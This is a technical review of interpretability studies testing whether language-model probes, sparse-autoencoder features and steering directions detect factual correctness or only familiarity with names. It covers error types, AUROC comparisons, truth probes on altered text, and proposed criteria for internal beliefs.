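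The same probes did worse when cities were involved, partly because the question about a city began with "What is" instead of "Who is". When both questions used the same wording, a probe trained on writers scored 0.999–1.000 on cities, but one trained on cities scored only 0.82–0.98 on writers. The wording of a prompt can therefore make a probe fail on new data, and a probe that succeeds may do so because it detects familiarity.

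### Wrong answers that look like recall

If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is wrong, but its answer has a basis in training text that often mentions him with that city. If it says that Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, was born in Portland, the answer may have nothing to do with her name. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) expected the model's internal states to resemble those of correct recall for the first kind of error, but not for the second.

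They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To sort the errors, they stopped later tokens from attending to the person's name and measured how much the output distribution changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

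The table gives the AUROC of several methods for separating each kind of error from Llama's right answers.

| Method | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views contain no information from inside the model, yet they detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probe did. Much of the probe's success on these errors could therefore come from detecting how well known the person is.

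Unassociated errors made up 94% of Llama's answers about the least popular group of people and 34% of those about the most popular. Between the same groups, associated errors rose from 1% to 14% of answers. People who mostly ask about celebrities will therefore see a larger share of the errors that are hardest to detect. This would be hard to see in an overall score, because associated errors were only 16% of Llama's errors. A probe that achieved both AUROC values in the table would score 0.89 on the natural mix of errors.

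The hidden states followed the same pattern. In the middle layers, the states at the person's name were about as large for associated errors as for right answers, but about 5% smaller for unassociated errors. In a later layer, the last token's states for unassociated errors formed their own cluster, while the states for associated errors and right answers overlapped.

Some of these results follow from how the researchers sorted the errors. They acknowledge that associated errors were bound to depend heavily on attention to the name. The sorting probably also made confident errors more likely to be classed as associated, because blocking the name can change an output concentrated on one answer more than one already spread out. This would help explain why answer probability failed on associated errors, much as semantic entropy failed on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors. The problem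 also affects the probe to some extent, since the last token's hidden state also determines how concentrated the output is.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. But the probe's AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors is above chance, so the hidden states do seem to contain some information about correctness.

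The researchers also fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The training taught it to refuse when it had little to recall, but not to tell misleading associations from correct ones.

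### Familiar names and correct answers

Brzezinka's experiment with Bielik compares familiarity and correctness for the same names. It included 42 real but obscure athletes in addition to the famous and invented ones. Brzezinka asked the model to say in one sentence who each person was.

One of the measures requires no labelled examples and no sampling. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in a layer, then:

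pᵢ = aᵢ² ÷ Σ aⱼ²

concentration = Σ pᵢ²

The concentration is 0.25 if four neurons are equally active and 1 if only one is active. Brzezinka also computed the entropy of the same values pᵢ and reported the better of the two measures.

These activation measures distinguished famous from invented athletes with AUROCs of 0.946–0.984 across the four models. Semantic entropy, computed from five sampled answers, scored 0.711–0.832. The activation measures separated famous from obscure real athletes at least as well (0.97–1.00), so the made-up names can't explain the result. They were much worse at distinguishing obscure real athletes from invented ones (0.70–0.82), which suggests that they mostly detect familiarity rather than whether an athlete exists.

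The models could recognise a name without giving correct facts about the person. Even the smallest model had a strong familiarity signal, but it didn't give five correct answers out of five about any of the 42 famous athletes. The largest model gave five correct answers for only 19 of them. The larger models also repeated themselves more about famous athletes, even when the repeated answer contained an invented detail.

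Among the famous athletes, the activation measures separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. In the largest model, their best AUROC was 0.68, about the same as for a simple measure of uncertainty about the first answer token. The probe reached 0.93, but the wrong-answer group had only nine athletes, and results for the other models were inconsistent. Semantic entropy predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78–0.87 in the three larger models, so the ranking of semantic entropy and the activation measures appears to reverse.

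But the comparison is not like for like. The activation figures cover only the 42 famous athletes, while those for semantic entropy cover all 126 and seem to use a stricter definition of a right answer. Suppose every answer about an obscure or invented athlete counts as wrong. The largest model then has 19 right answers and 107 wrong ones, of which 84 concern unfamiliar names and 23 concern famous athletes. A perfect familiarity detector with no information about correctness would have an AUROC of:

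(84 + 23 × 0.5) ÷ 107 = 0.89

This is slightly higher than semantic entropy's 0.87 for that model. Brzezinka would need to test both methods on the same famous athletes to show that semantic entropy detects correctness better.

The familiarity signal had little effect on whether Bielik answered. In 2,520 responses, the four models refused only twice and hedged once, even though two-thirds of the prompts concerned obscure or invented people. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones, but for only 7 of the famous ones.

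### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether a familiarity signal can cause a model to refuse to answer. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Each vector is a candidate feature, and its activation is its weight in the sum.

They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, the researchers calculated:

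separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. To find general features, they chose those whose lowest score across the four types was highest. One feature was active for "LeBron James" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers found these features in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, then used them to steer the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They asked 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the model refuse almost every time, while removing its direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the feature for known names reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about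 a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, but invented an answer after the researchers strengthened the feature for known names.

The added vectors were about twice the length of the model's usual hidden state. A vector of that size might disrupt any model, so the researchers steered with ten random features at the same strength for comparison. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

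Strengthening the feature for unknown names also made the attention heads that extract facts about a name attend less to that name. Familiarity with a name can therefore affect whether the model recalls a fact about it, but this result doesn't show that familiarity affects which fact the model recalls.

Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The best one in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It seems to detect uncertainty, so it would not help identify errors the model makes confidently.

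### Truth probes on unusual text

Other researchers train probes to classify written statements as true or false. Haller and colleagues tested how well these probes work when the text looks less like the model's training data. They added typing errors and punctuation, changed the word order, negated statements, and translated them into French and Spanish.

A new probe was trained and tested on each altered version of the text. A probe trained on the original statements might fail on altered ones only because it had learned the wrong pattern, but if a new probe also fails, the information is probably harder to extract.

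To measure how unusual a text was, the researchers used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated simple true statements from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the statements' perplexity rose, meaning as the model gave their tokens lower probability. The same decline appeared across four model families and four datasets. The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly in a standard test as for the full set, so a correct answer did not mean that the information behind it was robust.

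Among the models compared, the probe's performance declined most steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and almost not at all for Gemma-3 4B. But when the researchers asked the Llama models directly whether statements were true, the larger ones were slightly more robust. This decline therefore doesn't mean that a larger model's answers are as fragile as the probe's performance.

The newly trained probes, however, did about as well on negated statements as on the originals. Truth probes in earlier work had often failed on negated statements, and those failures seem to come from the old probes rather than the model's hidden states. Heavy typing errors and poor translations can remove information from the text itself, so tests that use them may exaggerate how fragile the model's representation is.

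### How a truth direction can arise

A language model is trained to predict text, so it is not obvious why its hidden states should separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they do because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked about 2.1% of events as definitely not having happened. Two events from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict.

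The researchers built a small model to test the idea. Each training example contained a subject and an attribute, followed by another subject and attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes were right, and otherwise both were random. If the model recognises whether the first attribute is right, it can predict the second one better. With a very large number of possible attributes, the average saving in bits is:

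−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The entropy of the true/false label is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even with 99% true examples, the model learned to separate true from false ones. It memorised the right attributes within about 1,000 batches and began to make this distinction after about 7,500.

The model does this by comparing the attribute it has memorised with the one in the text. If they match, parts of the two vectors cancel and the hidden state becomes smaller. Layer normalisation, which entropy neurons also use, then makes the next prediction more confident. If they don't match, the prediction stays more spread out.

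In this experiment, "true" means the attribute that the training data usually gives for a subject. If most of the training text repeated a myth, the same mechanism would mark the myth as true. It might also miss errors caused by strong associations. If a model says "Chicago" because the city is strongly associated with Obama, comparing the answer with that association could produce a match. Neither study tests this link, and Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as only one way truth encodings could arise.

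### Four criteria for an internal belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for deciding when an internal representation is like a belief. They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs don't work on it. For example, economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but they can't pay a model.

Each criterion is a matter of degree. The table applies the criteria to Haller and colleagues' probe results for Llama 3.1 8B on simple true and false statements.

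| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation usually matches what is true | Strong, with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements |
| Coherence | Judgements about related statements fit together | Limited, because success on negated statements doesn't show that the scores for a statement and its negation fit together |
| Uniformity | The same representation works across subjects and wordings | Weak, because AUROC falls on unusual text even with a new probe |
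| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | None, because the probes only read the hidden states |

Most probe studies report accuracy first, but accuracy alone is weak evidence of a belief. Ferrando and colleagues' features, by contrast, work across several types of name and affect the model's output, but they don't represent whether any particular statement is true. They could explain why a model answers a question about Obama, but they don't show whether it represents his birthplace correctly.

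### The reply from steering

People who think that probes can detect facts reply that steering provides the missing evidence that models use what the probes detect. Ravfogel and colleagues put true or false sentences before sentences about which language a person speaks. Llama-3-8B gave the correct language a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

They then used the kind of steering that had corrected some wrong answers in *HACK*. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states for true and false sentences, and added three times that difference to the model's states in one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences. The false sentences came from replacing the right attribute with a wrong one, so familiarity with the subject can't easily explain the difference.

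This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but the direction might only affect how heavily the model relies on the associations it recalls. In the sentences about languages, the strongest association was usually correct, so relying on it more would make the right answer more likely. If the strongest association with Obama's birthplace were Chicago, the same steering could make that wrong answer more likely.

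The probe in *Inside-Out* ranked answers to the same question, so familiarity with the subject can't explain its results either. But the results might reflect how strongly the model associates each answer with the subject.

Researchers could separate these explanations with pairs of questions about the same person. For example, they could ask where Obama was born and where he taught law, and have the probe score "Honolulu" and "Chicago" as answers to both. What the probe detects would determine its preferences:

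| What the probe detects | Born in | Taught law in |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with Obama | No preference | No preference |
| Strength of association with Obama | The same city for both | The same city for both |
| The facts | Honolulu | Chicago |

The test would need many such pairs, with wordings and relations absent from the probe's training data. The most informative pairs would be those where the model consistently gives the same city for both questions, because the probe could not succeed on them by detecting the answer the model usually gives.

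Researchers could then steer the model along the direction the probe found. If the direction carries information about the facts, steering should change the model's answer about the birthplace from Chicago to Honolulu and leave its answer about teaching law unchanged. If the model instead became more confident in Chicago for both questions, or declined to answer either, the direction would more likely represent confidence in recall or familiarity with the name.
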